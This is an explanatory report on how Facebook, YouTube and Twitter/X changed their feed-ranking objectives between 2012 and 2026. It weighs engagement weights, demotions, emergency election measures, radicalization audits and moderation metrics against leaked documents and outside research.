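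Other researchers concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was giving angry voices more reach. They wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

Political parties gave Facebook similar accounts. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's researchers, who wrote up these conversations in April 2019, heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to ones that did better on the platform.

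All of these witnesses had something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that campaigns negatively has a reason to blame an algorithm instead of itself. The finding about clicks is a correlation, and an outrageous story may draw both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. Still, the parties admitted to conduct that reflected badly on them, and parties in several countries described the same incentive.

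Public data are consistent with their account but don't prove it. In March 2019, Nieman Lab reported that engagement in early 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018, according to the tracking company NewsWhip. "Angry" was the leading reaction to political content. Nieman Lab added that the same material might have risen even without the algorithm.

Facebook replied that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. Its spokesperson also told Fox Business, in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that engaging with friends and family on the platform was better for people's well-being than the alternative. The point about history is correct, but Facebook's own staff had made a narrower claim, that the new weights gave publishers and political parties a reason to post more divisive material. That can be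 true even if most polarization has other causes. The published documents do not show how much angrier the posts in the feed became.

### The angry reaction goes from five points to zero

In late 2017, before MSI launched, a Facebook employee asked colleagues whether giving reactions five times the weight of a like would favour controversial posts. The employee wrote that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while one headed "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would get angry faces and five times the distribution. According to a report on the leaks carried by Canal Meio, a colleague replied that this was possible but the company was working to avoid promoting "engagement bait".

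Facebook first cut the weight of every reaction equally, from five points in 2017 to four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020 (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*). By then the company's researchers had found that angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts than on other posts about politics and health. But some staff were reluctant to rank emotions. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another said that posts that make people angry may be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. Their worry was reasonable, because a lower weight for anger would affect posts about real injustices as well as posts that spread lies.

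In September 2020 Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. It made "love" worth two likes, and published accounts disagree about whether "sad" was worth one or two. Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

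Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off after all. That is true of this change, but it removed unusually little of what Facebook was measuring. Users clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at one and a half points each, angry reactions were worth only about 1% as much as likes. The same result might not hold for comments and reshares, which made up far more of the score.

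Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the *Post*'s account. According to Techdirt, engineers had to assign weights to five new buttons, and gave them all the same high weight because they expressed stronger feelings than a like. The documents contain no sign that anyone at Facebook set out to promote anger, so this is a fair explanation of the original decision. It does less to justify the nearly three years between the employee's question and the final cut.

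Facebook could adjust MSI faster when the metric reduced use of the app. In April 2018, it found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android each day. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it relied less on MSI and showed more recommended video.

Facebook later went further than giving the angry reaction zero weight. In its current description of the feed, Meta says it uses predictions of an angry reaction to reduce a post's distribution.

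### An exception for politics and health

The 2018 ranking also used a model that staff called "downstream MSI," which predicted how many comments and reshares a post would collect from other people after a user shared it. A post could therefore rise in someone's feed because their friends, and their friends' friends, were likely to comment on it or reshare it.

Staff had evidence that long chains of resharing spread falsehoods. In April 2019 a data scientist estimated that controls on "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original author, would cut political misinformation by 25% in links and by half in photos. One example was a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, altered to make her sound drunk. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) reported that nearly half of the video's views came from deep reshares.

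Facebook did not adopt those controls permanently, but it removed the downstream predictions from the ranking of health posts and "civic" posts (its term for politics and social issues). Hagey and Horwitz date this to the spring of 2020 and say that early tests had reduced the spread of false content. They give no figure for the reduction, and the estimates of 25% and half were for a different control. Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, wrote that Facebook began phasing out the prediction models for posts about politics or social issues in late 2019, and that the change was still in place in October 2021.

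This was a lasting change to what the software maximized, and it applied to every post on these subjects that Facebook could identify, whether or not the post was false or broke a rule. It is the best evidence that Facebook did more than police bad posts.

Identifying them was the difficulty. The exception relied on software that classified posts as civic or health-related, and staff knew that the civic classifier missed many posts in countries at risk of violence. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, a team proposed to test three measures that needed no classifier:

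- slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares;
- demoting any post that had already passed through two or more reshares;
- removing the downstream prediction for all posts, whatever their subject.

The test was to run for a month in most of the countries outside the United States that Facebook considered most at risk, with 1% of users in each of the three groups and 1% as a control. The team wrote that in crises like those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, such measures had caught more of the content that might lead to violence than anything else it had tried. It still intended to use them only in crises, and planned to judge them partly by their effect on MSI and on how often people opened the app.

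Zuckerberg declined to extend the downstream exception to posts in general if it reduced engagement, but the exception for politics grew. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said the company had decided that for sensitive subjects like politics, the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits.

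Facebook then began showing less news and politics. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes many changes that pushed such content down, and cites research finding that people who see more news know more and hold fewer false beliefs. Showing less of a whole subject reduces the reach of careful reports as well as false rumours, so it gives the more reliable political posts no advantage over the rest.

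### Emergency limits around the 2020 election

Facebook prepared a further set of ranking changes for the presidential election of November 2020. It called them "break-glass" measures, after the glass cover on a fire alarm, and intended them to be temporary. A letter in *Science* by five social scientists counted 63 such changes to the News Feed that year. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, described some of the 12 that appear in a leaked memo from the congressional committee on the Capitol attack, which he had helped to write:

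| Measure | After the election | After the attack of 6 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Demote probable hate speech and incitement in proportion to the software's confidence | Withdrawn in early December | Restored |
| Demote posts with keywords about voter fraud | Withdrawn on 30 November | Restored until the end of January |
| Demote publishers with low scores for news quality | Mostly withdrawn; kept for videos | Restored briefly |
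| Demote users who repeatedly posted claims that fact-checkers had rated false | Withdrawn in December | Restored temporarily |
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | Kept | Kept, as far as the public knows |

Unlike an ordinary demotion, the proportional demotion depended on how confident the software was that a post incited violence. A post lost 80% of its score if the software was 80% confident, and 30% if it was 30% confident. This let Facebook act on posts it was not sure enough about to remove. Internal messages suggest that this was highly effective, but catching most of the harmful posts meant acting on weak evidence and demoting many harmless posts too. Executives hesitated before accepting this.

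The measures did not stop the growth of "Stop the Steal", a movement built on the false claim that Joe Biden had won by fraud. Its first Facebook group had more than 360,000 members when the company removed it on 5 November, and supporters moved to other groups. As the movement grew, Facebook lowered the daily limit on group invitations from 100 to 30 per member. Its staff later found that 0.3% of members had sent 30% of the invitations.

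On 6 January 2021, a crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the election result. Facebook restored many of the measures it had withdrawn and added others. Managers approved several of these measures at emergency meetings that day, according to Fortune (2021). Facebook also capped the weight its ranking gave to live video at 60. The weight had previously gone as high as 600 because the company wanted people to broadcast more, and staff had linked the high weight to the rapid spread of several low-quality videos.

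Haugen said that Facebook had switched off the protections after the election "to prioritize growth over safety". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that an internal spreadsheet showed Facebook had rolled back as many as 22 measures. Rosen replied that the company had withdrawn some of them gradually as warning signs such as user reports returned to normal, and had kept many until the inauguration. He called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled one item in a long list of precautions.

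The dates support part of each account. Facebook withdrew several important measures five or six weeks before the attack, while false claims about the election were still spreading. Its decision to restore them suggests that it withdrew them too early. But no one has shown that keeping them would have prevented the attack, and the groups grew even though the limits on invitations stayed in force throughout.

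Facebook said it made the measures temporary because they were blunt. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that limiting long chains of reshares reduced "completely benign speech" as much as inflammatory posts, so the company used it sparingly. Some of the integrity staff wanted to make that limit permanent. Because it applied regardless of a post's content, it also caught harmful posts that classifiers missed.

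Jackson thinks the news-quality scores support the allegation that Meta could solve its problem with untrustworthy information by optimizing for quality. The measures show that Facebook had a working alternative signal and could switch it on within days. They are weaker evidence of how well it worked, because Facebook changed dozens of things at once and the exact timing and effects of most of them remain secret. For this reason, the letter in *Science* argued that the measures complicated a published experiment on the 2020 feed.

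Facebook did not treat the package as a model for later elections. Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding* quotes Samidh Chakrabarti, the former head of Facebook's civic integrity team, on Meta's plans for the 2022 US midterms. He said the plans did not mention temporary ranking changes, and that this mattered much more than any specific moderation policy.

### Predicted engagement remained the target

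Zuckerberg had introduced MSI as a "major change". In 2021, after the leaks, a Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that it had not been a "sea change", because the company had already counted likes, comments and shares. Both descriptions are partly accurate. The order of posts changed enough that Breitbart, a right-wing news site, lost 46% of its traffic in six months, but Facebook ranked posts mainly by predicted engagement both before and after January 2018.

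Meta's current description of how it ranks posts from friends, groups and followed Pages lists more than 100 prediction models, grouped by how well they identify posts that people will value. Models in the top group, which Meta tends to use most, predict whether someone will click on, share, react to, comment on or spend time looking at a post. They also predict how many further comments the post will get if that person shares it, so a downstream prediction is still among the main ones for at least some posts. The prediction drawn from "worth your time" surveys is in the second group.

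Between 2018 and 2021, Facebook replaced its ranking weights, revised them several times, and created a lasting exception for two of the subjects where false posts do the most harm. The evidence suggests that Facebook changed which kinds of engagement counted, and for which subjects, but that its feed still mainly maximized predicted engagement. Facebook came closest to abandoning that goal in the weeks around the 2020 election, then withdrew most of the measures it had introduced.

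## 2017 to 2026: ranking changes at YouTube and Twitter

YouTube changed its ranking objective more than Facebook did. After its scandals, YouTube began to limit recommendations of a class of videos that didn't break its rules, and it gradually added viewers' ratings to what its ranking software maximizes. Twitter (later X) kept ranking posts by engagement but published enough of its code for outsiders to see how.

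### Watch time as the target

YouTube recommends videos mainly on its homepage and in the "Up Next" panel beside the video that is playing. In 2021 YouTube said that recommendations accounted for more viewing than searches or channel subscriptions did.

In March 2012 YouTube began ranking suggested videos by watch time instead of clicks, which had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. It did the same for search in October. YouTube wanted to lengthen the whole visit, and it told video makers that a video would do well if it led people to keep watching, whether or not they stayed with that video. Views immediately fell by 20%, but total viewing time rose.

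Efrati reported in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* that YouTube's managers set a target in late 2012 to increase viewing about tenfold, to a billion hours a day, by the end of 2016. YouTube announced in February 2017 that it had reached a billion.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the software that ranked videos during this period. Covington and his colleagues modified a standard method for predicting clicks, weighting each click by the time the person then spent watching. Suppose YouTube shows a video N times, k people click on it, and together they watch for T minutes. The model learns to estimate T ÷ (N − k). Because few people click, this is close to the average minutes watched per showing.

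A video with a misleading title might get 50 clicks from 1,000 showings but hold each viewer for only a minute. Its score, the total minutes watched divided by the number of showings without a click, would be 50 ÷ 950, or about 0.05. A lecture that gets 20 clicks from 1,000 showings and holds each viewer for five minutes scores 100 ÷ 980, or about 0.10, so it ranks higher. But a conspiracy film that gets 20 clicks and holds each viewer for an hour scores 1,200 ÷ 980, or about 1.2. Critics inside and outside the company said that watch time therefore rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

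### Two boycotts and 10,000 reviewers

Advertisers boycotted YouTube twice in 2017, according to Axios' *Google plans to have 10,000 human content reviewers in 2018* (2017). The first boycott began in March, after companies found their ads running next to terrorist videos. The second came late in the year, over disturbing videos aimed at children and sexualized videos of children. *10,000 Google staff set to police YouTube content* reported that YouTube pulled 150,000 videos of children on which users had left lewd comments.

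In *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, Wojcicki then pledged to have more than 10,000 people across Google moderating content. As Streaming Media's *YouTube Will Grow Video Moderation Team to Over 10,000 in 2018* pointed out, she did not say how many already did this work or how many would transfer from other jobs, so the pledge does not show how much YouTube expanded its reviewing. She also promised more detection software, regular reports on removals and stricter rules about which channels could carry ads. Since June, reviewers had checked nearly 2 million videos for violent extremism, and YouTube had removed more than 150,000.

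Her announcement did not change recommendations. NDTV reported that YouTube had updated them a week earlier to favour the videos that users would find most "gratifying", but that change served viewers' tastes and did not address the complaints. Moderation and stricter ad rules were a fair answer to the advertisers, who mainly objected to where their ads appeared, but did nothing about legal videos that misled people and held their attention.

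### The demotion of borderline videos in 2019

On 25 January 2019 YouTube said it would less often recommend "borderline content", which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so, and videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures for serious illnesses, claims that the earth is flat, and plainly false accounts of the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Up Next* (Kelleher 2019) notes that the announcement came a day after BuzzFeed described how YouTube's recommendations led viewers to conspiracy theories.

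The process has four steps:

1. Evaluators from outside the company watch a sample of videos and judge them against public guidelines. They consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors assess claims about medical treatments.
2. YouTube combines these opinions into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline or harmful misinformation.
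3. Engineers use the scored videos to train a classifier, which then estimates what evaluators would have concluded about videos they have never seen. In 2019 it was checking hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.
4. The recommendation software demotes any video that the classifier marks as borderline. The video stays on YouTube. People can still find it by searching, and YouTube may still recommend it to the channel's subscribers.

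Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that by June, views of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50% in the United States. In December, YouTube gave the figure that people now usually quote, a 70% fall. According to a footnote in YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, this figure measures the time Americans spent watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. It compares the average over 28 days in September and October 2019 with January 2019, when YouTube began demoting such videos.

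The 70% figure leaves out viewing through searches, subscriptions and links on other websites. It also depends on YouTube's judgment of which videos were borderline. YouTube did not give the number of hours or estimate what its classifier missed. The figure is good evidence that YouTube cut recommendations of the videos it had identified, but it does not show that people watched 70% less misinformation.

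Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, tested the change independently. They trained a classifier to recognize conspiracy videos and collected about 8 million recommendations over 15 months from more than a thousand popular news and information channels. Conspiracy recommendations fell sharply until May 2019, then partly recovered, and ended about 40% below their level at the time of the announcement. YouTube had almost stopped recommending some theories, such as a flat earth, but still recommended others. The researchers collected recommendations without logging in, so they could not see what YouTube showed to people with a history of watching such videos. Still, their result confirms that YouTube reduced conspiracy recommendations, and suggests that the reduction was smaller for conspiracy videos in general than for those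 YouTube had chosen to count.

By March 2021, YouTube had extended the demotions to every country where it operates. Its stated goal is to keep views of borderline videos that come from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. This is not a demanding limit, because YouTube had said in 2019 that such videos already made up "a fraction of 1%" of what Americans watched.

YouTube says it gave up little by demoting tabloid-style and borderline videos. When it demoted the tabloid-style ones, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Borderline videos also earn little, because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. In 2021 the company said that borderline content was not on average more engaging than other content, and that flat-earth videos got far fewer views than round-earth videos. By then it had been demoting flat-earth videos for two years, so the comparison is weak evidence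 of how they would have done otherwise.

For most videos, the demotion did not change what the ranking software optimized for. YouTube went further with news, science and medicine. Evaluators also rate how authoritative a channel is, based partly on its expertise and reputation, and the software promotes highly rated news and information videos. YouTube says quality matters "much more than engagement" on these subjects. This comes close to changing the software's objective for one part of the site, because the software can rank a bad video below a good one without first identifying it as bad. But YouTube has not published how much weight it gives authority relative to watch time.

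### From watch time to satisfaction

YouTube says it began focusing on satisfaction in 2016, before either boycott. As part of the change, it asks viewers in surveys to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. YouTube predicts the ratings of people who don't answer, and sets aside some real answers to test the predictions.

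The scandals pushed YouTube further in the same direction. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that YouTube had introduced two internal measures in the previous two years. One was total time on the site, including time spent on comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people looking at their phones. YouTube had not yet decided how to calculate quality watch time, and would not say whether it had stopped using ordinary watch time.

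*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019), a paper by Google engineers, gave a more exact account of a ranking system for YouTube. The system predicts "engagement", which covers clicks and time spent watching, and "satisfaction", which covers likes, ratings and dismissals. It multiplies the predictions together, using weights that engineers set by hand.

The weights determine how much predicted satisfaction affects the ranking. In an invented example, the system predicts that viewers will watch one video for ten minutes and give it two stars, and watch another for six minutes and give it four. If both predictions have full weight, the scores are 10 × 2 = 20 and 6 × 4 = 24, so the second video ranks higher. If satisfaction counts only through its square root, the scores are about 14.1 and 12, and the first ranks higher. Zhao and colleagues do not publish the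 weights, so their paper shows that by 2019 YouTube had a system that ranked by more than watch time, but not that satisfaction had become the main target.

Stronger evidence comes from Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, who describe a system that YouTube launched on its video pages, and later on its homepage and in Shorts, its feed of short videos. Its main goal is long-term "user satisfaction on watches", and other goals act as limits that the software must respect. Instead of weights set by hand, a small neural network learns how to combine the predictions. In simplified form, the score of a video is:

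score = c ÷ (c + a) × L

Here c is the chance that a viewer who reaches the video in the list clicks on it, a is the chance that the viewer gives up on the list at that point, and L is the extra satisfaction YouTube expects over time if the viewer clicks instead of giving up. When the engineers ignored what people would do after giving up on the list, recommendations on the video page did 0.2% better by the company's measure, but YouTube as a whole did 0.46% worse. The software had counted satisfaction that viewers would have found elsewhere on the site as a gain from its recommendations.

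This is an objective-level change, and YouTube put it into use across its main products. But the paper cites another publication for its definition of satisfaction, so it does not show how much the measure depends on surveys and how much on watching. YouTube's help pages now list "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of two goals, along with helping people find videos they want to watch.

Viewers may be satisfied with videos that misinform them. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that the latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. In 2021, YouTube wrote that it didn't want to recommend flat-earth videos, even though someone might be very satisfied with one. Surveys can correct for videos that people regret watching but not for falsehoods they enjoy, so YouTube also needed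 the demotions.

There is also some doubt about how much YouTube's software responds to users' dissatisfaction. *Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla Foundation, 2022) compared different ways of rejecting videos, using data from more than 20,000 volunteers who installed a browser extension. Pressing "dislike" prevented only 12% of unwanted similar recommendations, and "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. YouTube replied that its controls do not block whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers.

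### What outside audits found about radicalization

Critics of YouTube often said that its recommendation software led ordinary viewers step by step to extremism. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) gave this claim some support. It examined more than 330,000 videos and 72 million comments, and found that many people who commented on white nationalist channels had earlier commented only on milder ones. But comments do not show how people got from one channel to another.

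*Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) used the web browsing records of about 310,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right videos did not become more common as a viewing session went on, as they should have if recommendations were pulling people towards the far right. The audience for these videos was small and stable, and its members also tended to read far-right material elsewhere on the web. The study could not observe YouTube's recommendations directly, because the records showed only which pages people visited.

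Chen and colleagues (2023) studied who watches extremist channels in *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels*. In 2020, 1,181 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded both what they watched and what YouTube recommended. Only 0.6% of them accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Most of these viewers had scored high on hostility towards women or racial minorities in earlier surveys, and they often subscribed to the channels or reached them through links on other sites. YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who did not subscribe to them.

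Researchers who used automated accounts got less uniform results. In *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System for Ideologically Congenial, Extreme, and Problematic Recommendations*, Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts on videos with different political leanings and had them follow the recommendations. The recommended videos did not become meaningfully more extreme. But a growing share came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, especially for accounts trained on very right-wing videos. That share never exceeded 2.5%, though more than a third of accounts received at least one such recommendation.

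An automated account that follows every recommendation does not behave like a person, and a person's viewing history reflects both the recommendations and the person's own choices. To separate the two, *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) used automated accounts that first watched the same videos as a real user. One account then kept copying the user, while the others chose only from YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users did, and the difference was largest for the most partisan users.

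These studies are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was leading large numbers of moderate viewers to extremism after 2019, but weaker evidence about the years before, when critics first made the charge. Only the 2021 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues follows viewers through that earlier period, and it had no data on the recommendations they received. Chen and colleagues suggest that YouTube's 2019 changes may explain their result. If so, the demotions worked, but nobody outside the company has data on recommendations to the same people before and after the changes.

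The audits also measure exposure, which may not change opinions. *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (Liu et al., 2025) tested this by giving nearly 9,000 people balanced or slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube's interface. The slant affected what people watched but had little effect on their political attitudes. The sessions were short, so the experiment cannot rule out effects from years of viewing. It also cannot rule out effects on the few people who are most susceptible.

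### Twitter's "healthy conversation"

Twitter's first large ranking change after the election targeted abusive replies. In March 2018 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, committed the company to improving the "health" of public conversation. Two months later Del Harvey and David Gasca wrote in the company post *Serving Healthy Conversation* that most abuse reports were about less than 1% of accounts, and that much of what people reported broke no rule.

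Twitter began to rank replies and search results partly by how their authors behaved. The warning signs included an unconfirmed email address, several accounts opened at the same time, and repeated messages to people who did not follow the sender. Twitter moved replies from such accounts behind a "Show more replies" button. In early tests, abuse reports from search fell by 4% and abuse reports from conversations fell by 8%.

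This was an unusual form of demotion because the software did not need to analyze what a post said. It could act on insults in any language and on users who knew how to stay within the rules. The company reported a modest effect in early tests, and the main timeline continued to rank posts by predicted engagement.

### The weights published in 2023

Replies earned far more than retweets or likes in the code that Twitter published in 2023, while Musk was cutting its safety staff. The full list of weights for the main timeline, which the company added that April, also includes penalties:

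| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| The viewer replies and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| The viewer replies | 13.5 |
| The viewer opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post | 12 |
| The viewer opens the conversation and likes or replies to a post | 11 |
| The viewer opens the conversation and stays at least two minutes | 10 |
| The viewer retweets | 1 |
| The viewer likes | 0.5 |
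| The viewer watches at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| The viewer asks to see less, or blocks or mutes the author | −74 |
| The viewer reports the post | −369 |

A report lowered a post's score by about as much as 27 replies raised it. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying, and a 0.2% chance of getting a response from the author. Those predictions add 0.025 + 0.135 + 0.15 = 0.31 to the post's score. A 0.1% chance that the viewer reports the post subtracts 0.369, which brings the total to −0.059.

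The negative weights improved on a sum of clicks and likes because they could penalize a post that no moderator had seen. But the software predicted reports separately for each viewer, so an insulting post would score badly for the people it insulted and well for those who enjoyed it and were unlikely to report it. The weights reduced users' exposure to posts they disliked but did not reward accuracy.

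According to the notes published with the code, Twitter's engineers first set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, which is why rare actions such as reports have large weights. They then adjusted the weights from time to time "to optimize for platform metrics". The large penalty for a report therefore does not show that Twitter valued safety above engagement.

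### The code X released in 2026

In January 2025 Musk wrote that X's goal was to maximize "unregretted user-seconds", and that too much negative material was increasing the time people spent on X but not the time they were glad to have spent there. The goal resembles YouTube's valued watchtime, but X did not describe a survey or any other method for measuring regret, so the statement is not evidence that X changed its target.

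X published a new version of its ranking code in January 2026. Posts are now selected by a neural network based on Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. The network uses a user's recent activity to predict which of fifteen actions the user will take on a post. X said it had removed every hand-built feature and most of the hand-written rules. A separate step lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author so that no single author fills the feed.

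X's ranking still ends with a weighted sum of predicted actions. X replaced its prediction method but still predicts engagement. The January release left out the values of the weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether one user report still outweighs 27 replies.

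## 2016 to 2026: what the moderation spending bought, and how it was cut back

While Facebook was adjusting its ranking weights, it also spent billions of dollars on moderation. By its own count, it had 10,000 people working on safety and security in 2016 and 40,000 in 2021. It reported about the same number until late 2024, then narrowed its enforcement and began using AI to do much of its human reviewers' work.

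### Staff and spending

In September 2021, days after *The Wall Street Journal* published its first articles based on Haugen's documents, Facebook said it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016. Meta raised the total to more than $20 billion in its business practices report for 2023. In October 2024, its head of public policy for Canada gave members of parliament a figure of "more than $50 billion" (openparliament.ca, 2024).

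| Date | People | Spending since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10,000 | – |
| October 2019 | over 35,000 | – |
| September 2021 | 40,000 | over $13 billion |
| 2023 report | around 40,000 | over $20 billion |
| October 2024 | 40,000 | "more than $50 billion" |

The last total is hard to reconcile with the others. Zuckerberg told the Senate in January 2024 that Meta had spent about $5 billion the previous year, which would put the total nearer $25 billion by that autumn. The Canadian executive may have misspoken or used a wider definition, so $20 billion is the safer figure.

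These numbers all come from Facebook and cover more than moderators. Wagner (2021), in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*, reported that the 40,000 included outside contractors who moderate content. In 2020 Facebook said about 15,000 people reviewed posts, so more than half of the total did other work, such as engineering or investigating fake accounts.

The money paid for a large moderation operation. Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* reported in 2021 that the company had blocked 3 billion fake accounts in six months, was removing 15 times as much hate speech as in 2017, and was working with more than 80 fact-checking organizations. New products also had to pass an "integrity review", in which staff looked for ways people might abuse them.

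### How Facebook measured success

Facebook emphasized two percentages because counts of removed posts measure a company's activity but not how much harmful material people still see.

Facebook's proactive rate is the share of removed posts that the company found before any user reported them. For hate speech, this rose from about 24% in late 2017 to more than 97% in 2021. Like the figure Facebook gave for Myanmar, the rate leaves out posts that nobody caught.

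Suppose users publish 10,000 posts that break a platform's hate speech rule. Software finds 950 of them, and reviewers remove another 50 after users complain. The second column shows the result if the company saves money by having reviewers handle half as many complaints.

| | All complaints handled | Half of complaints handled |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by software before a complaint | 950 | 950 |
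| Removed after a complaint | 50 | 25 |
| Left up | 9,000 | 9,025 |
| Proactive rate | 95% | 97.4% |

In both cases, about nine in ten rule-breaking posts stay up. The proactive rate improves when the company neglects complaints. The *Journal* reported in October 2021 that Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech in 2019, when reviewing hate speech was costing it $2 million a week. Facebook also made other changes that reduced the number of complaints.

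Meta still publishes proactive rates. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Reuters had reported in November 2025 that an internal Meta estimate from December 2024 put the number of "higher-risk" scam ads shown to users at about 15 billion a day. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the estimate counts each time an ad was shown and includes ads that Meta only suspected were scams. The 92% covers only ads that Meta removed, so it doesn't show what share of all scam ads Meta caught.

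The other percentage, prevalence, is the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook estimates it by sampling views and having people check whether the posts broke the rules. In the example, suppose the 9,000 posts left up got 110 views each and the 1,000 removed posts got 10 views each before removal. If the platform has 2 billion views in total, those million views of hate speech make prevalence 0.05%, even though the company removed only a tenth of the offending posts.

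### What the leaked documents estimated

According to the *Journal*, a senior Facebook engineer estimated in 2019 that automated systems were removing posts responsible for only about 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. He doubted that Facebook could raise this share beyond 10% to 20% in the short or medium term. In March 2021, another team at the company estimated the share at 3% to 5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

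Rosen replied the day the article appeared that the company's work on hate speech should not be judged by removals alone. He argued that prevalence was the right measure because it counts what people see, and said it had fallen by almost 50% in three quarters, to about 0.05% of views. A spokesman added that the leaked percentages covered only removals by AI and left out other actions, such as demotion.

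Both sets of figures can be true, as the example shows. Rosen was right that prevalence is the better general measure. It gives more weight to a post seen by a million people than to one seen by ten, and it falls when a demotion works. The measure also had some independent support. The accounting firm EY audited the enforcement figures for late 2021 at Meta's request and found them fairly stated.

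But prevalence is an average, and users see different feeds. At 0.05%, someone who scrolls through 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days. If all the hate speech views went to 1% of users, each of them would see about ten such posts a day. Prevalence can also fall without better moderation. For instance, adding 2 billion views of harmless videos to the example would halve it. It also leaves out borderline content, because it covers only what the rules forbid.

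The most important implication of the leaked estimates is that feed ranking determines how far most rule-breaking posts travel, because software removes so few of them. This is a strong argument for measures that don't depend on detecting those posts, such as limits on long chains of reshares.

### Prominent accounts and other languages

Facebook's enforcement was also uneven. The *Journal* reported in September 2021 that a program called "cross-check", or XCheck, gave special treatment to at least 5.8 million accounts belonging to politicians, celebrities, journalists and others. Facebook could remove an ordinary user's post at once if it appeared to break a rule, but for many accounts in the program it left the post up until better-trained staff had reviewed it. It exempted some accounts from enforcement altogether.

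In 2019 the footballer Neymar posted nude pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape. Facebook would normally have deleted the pictures, but its cross-check program kept moderators from removing them for more than a day, and 56 million people saw them. Facebook estimated in an internal summary that rule-breaking posts protected by the program received at least 16.4 billion views in 2020 before they were removed.

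Facebook defended its second-check program as a way to avoid mistakes, for instance with journalists reporting from war zones. That is a good reason to review some removals twice, but it doesn't require leaving every post up in the meantime. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its content decisions, concluded in December 2022 that the program seemed more directly structured to satisfy business concerns. It said decisions took more than five days on average.

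The protection for prominent accounts also worked against the purpose of ranking fixes. These accounts have the largest audiences, so taking their posts down a day late can expose more people to harmful content than leaving thousands of ordinary users' posts up.

Detection gaps were often larger in languages other than English. *The New York Times* reported in October 2021 that the United States accounted for 87% of the time Facebook budgeted for classifying misinformation, although North America had only about 10% of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figure excluded its third-party fact-checkers, most of whom work in other countries. Staff estimated that Facebook had acted on 0.23% of hate speech posts in Afghanistan over 30 days. Software meant to find terrorist content in Arabic made the opposite error, wrongly deleting nonviolent posts 77% of the time, according to another internal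 document.

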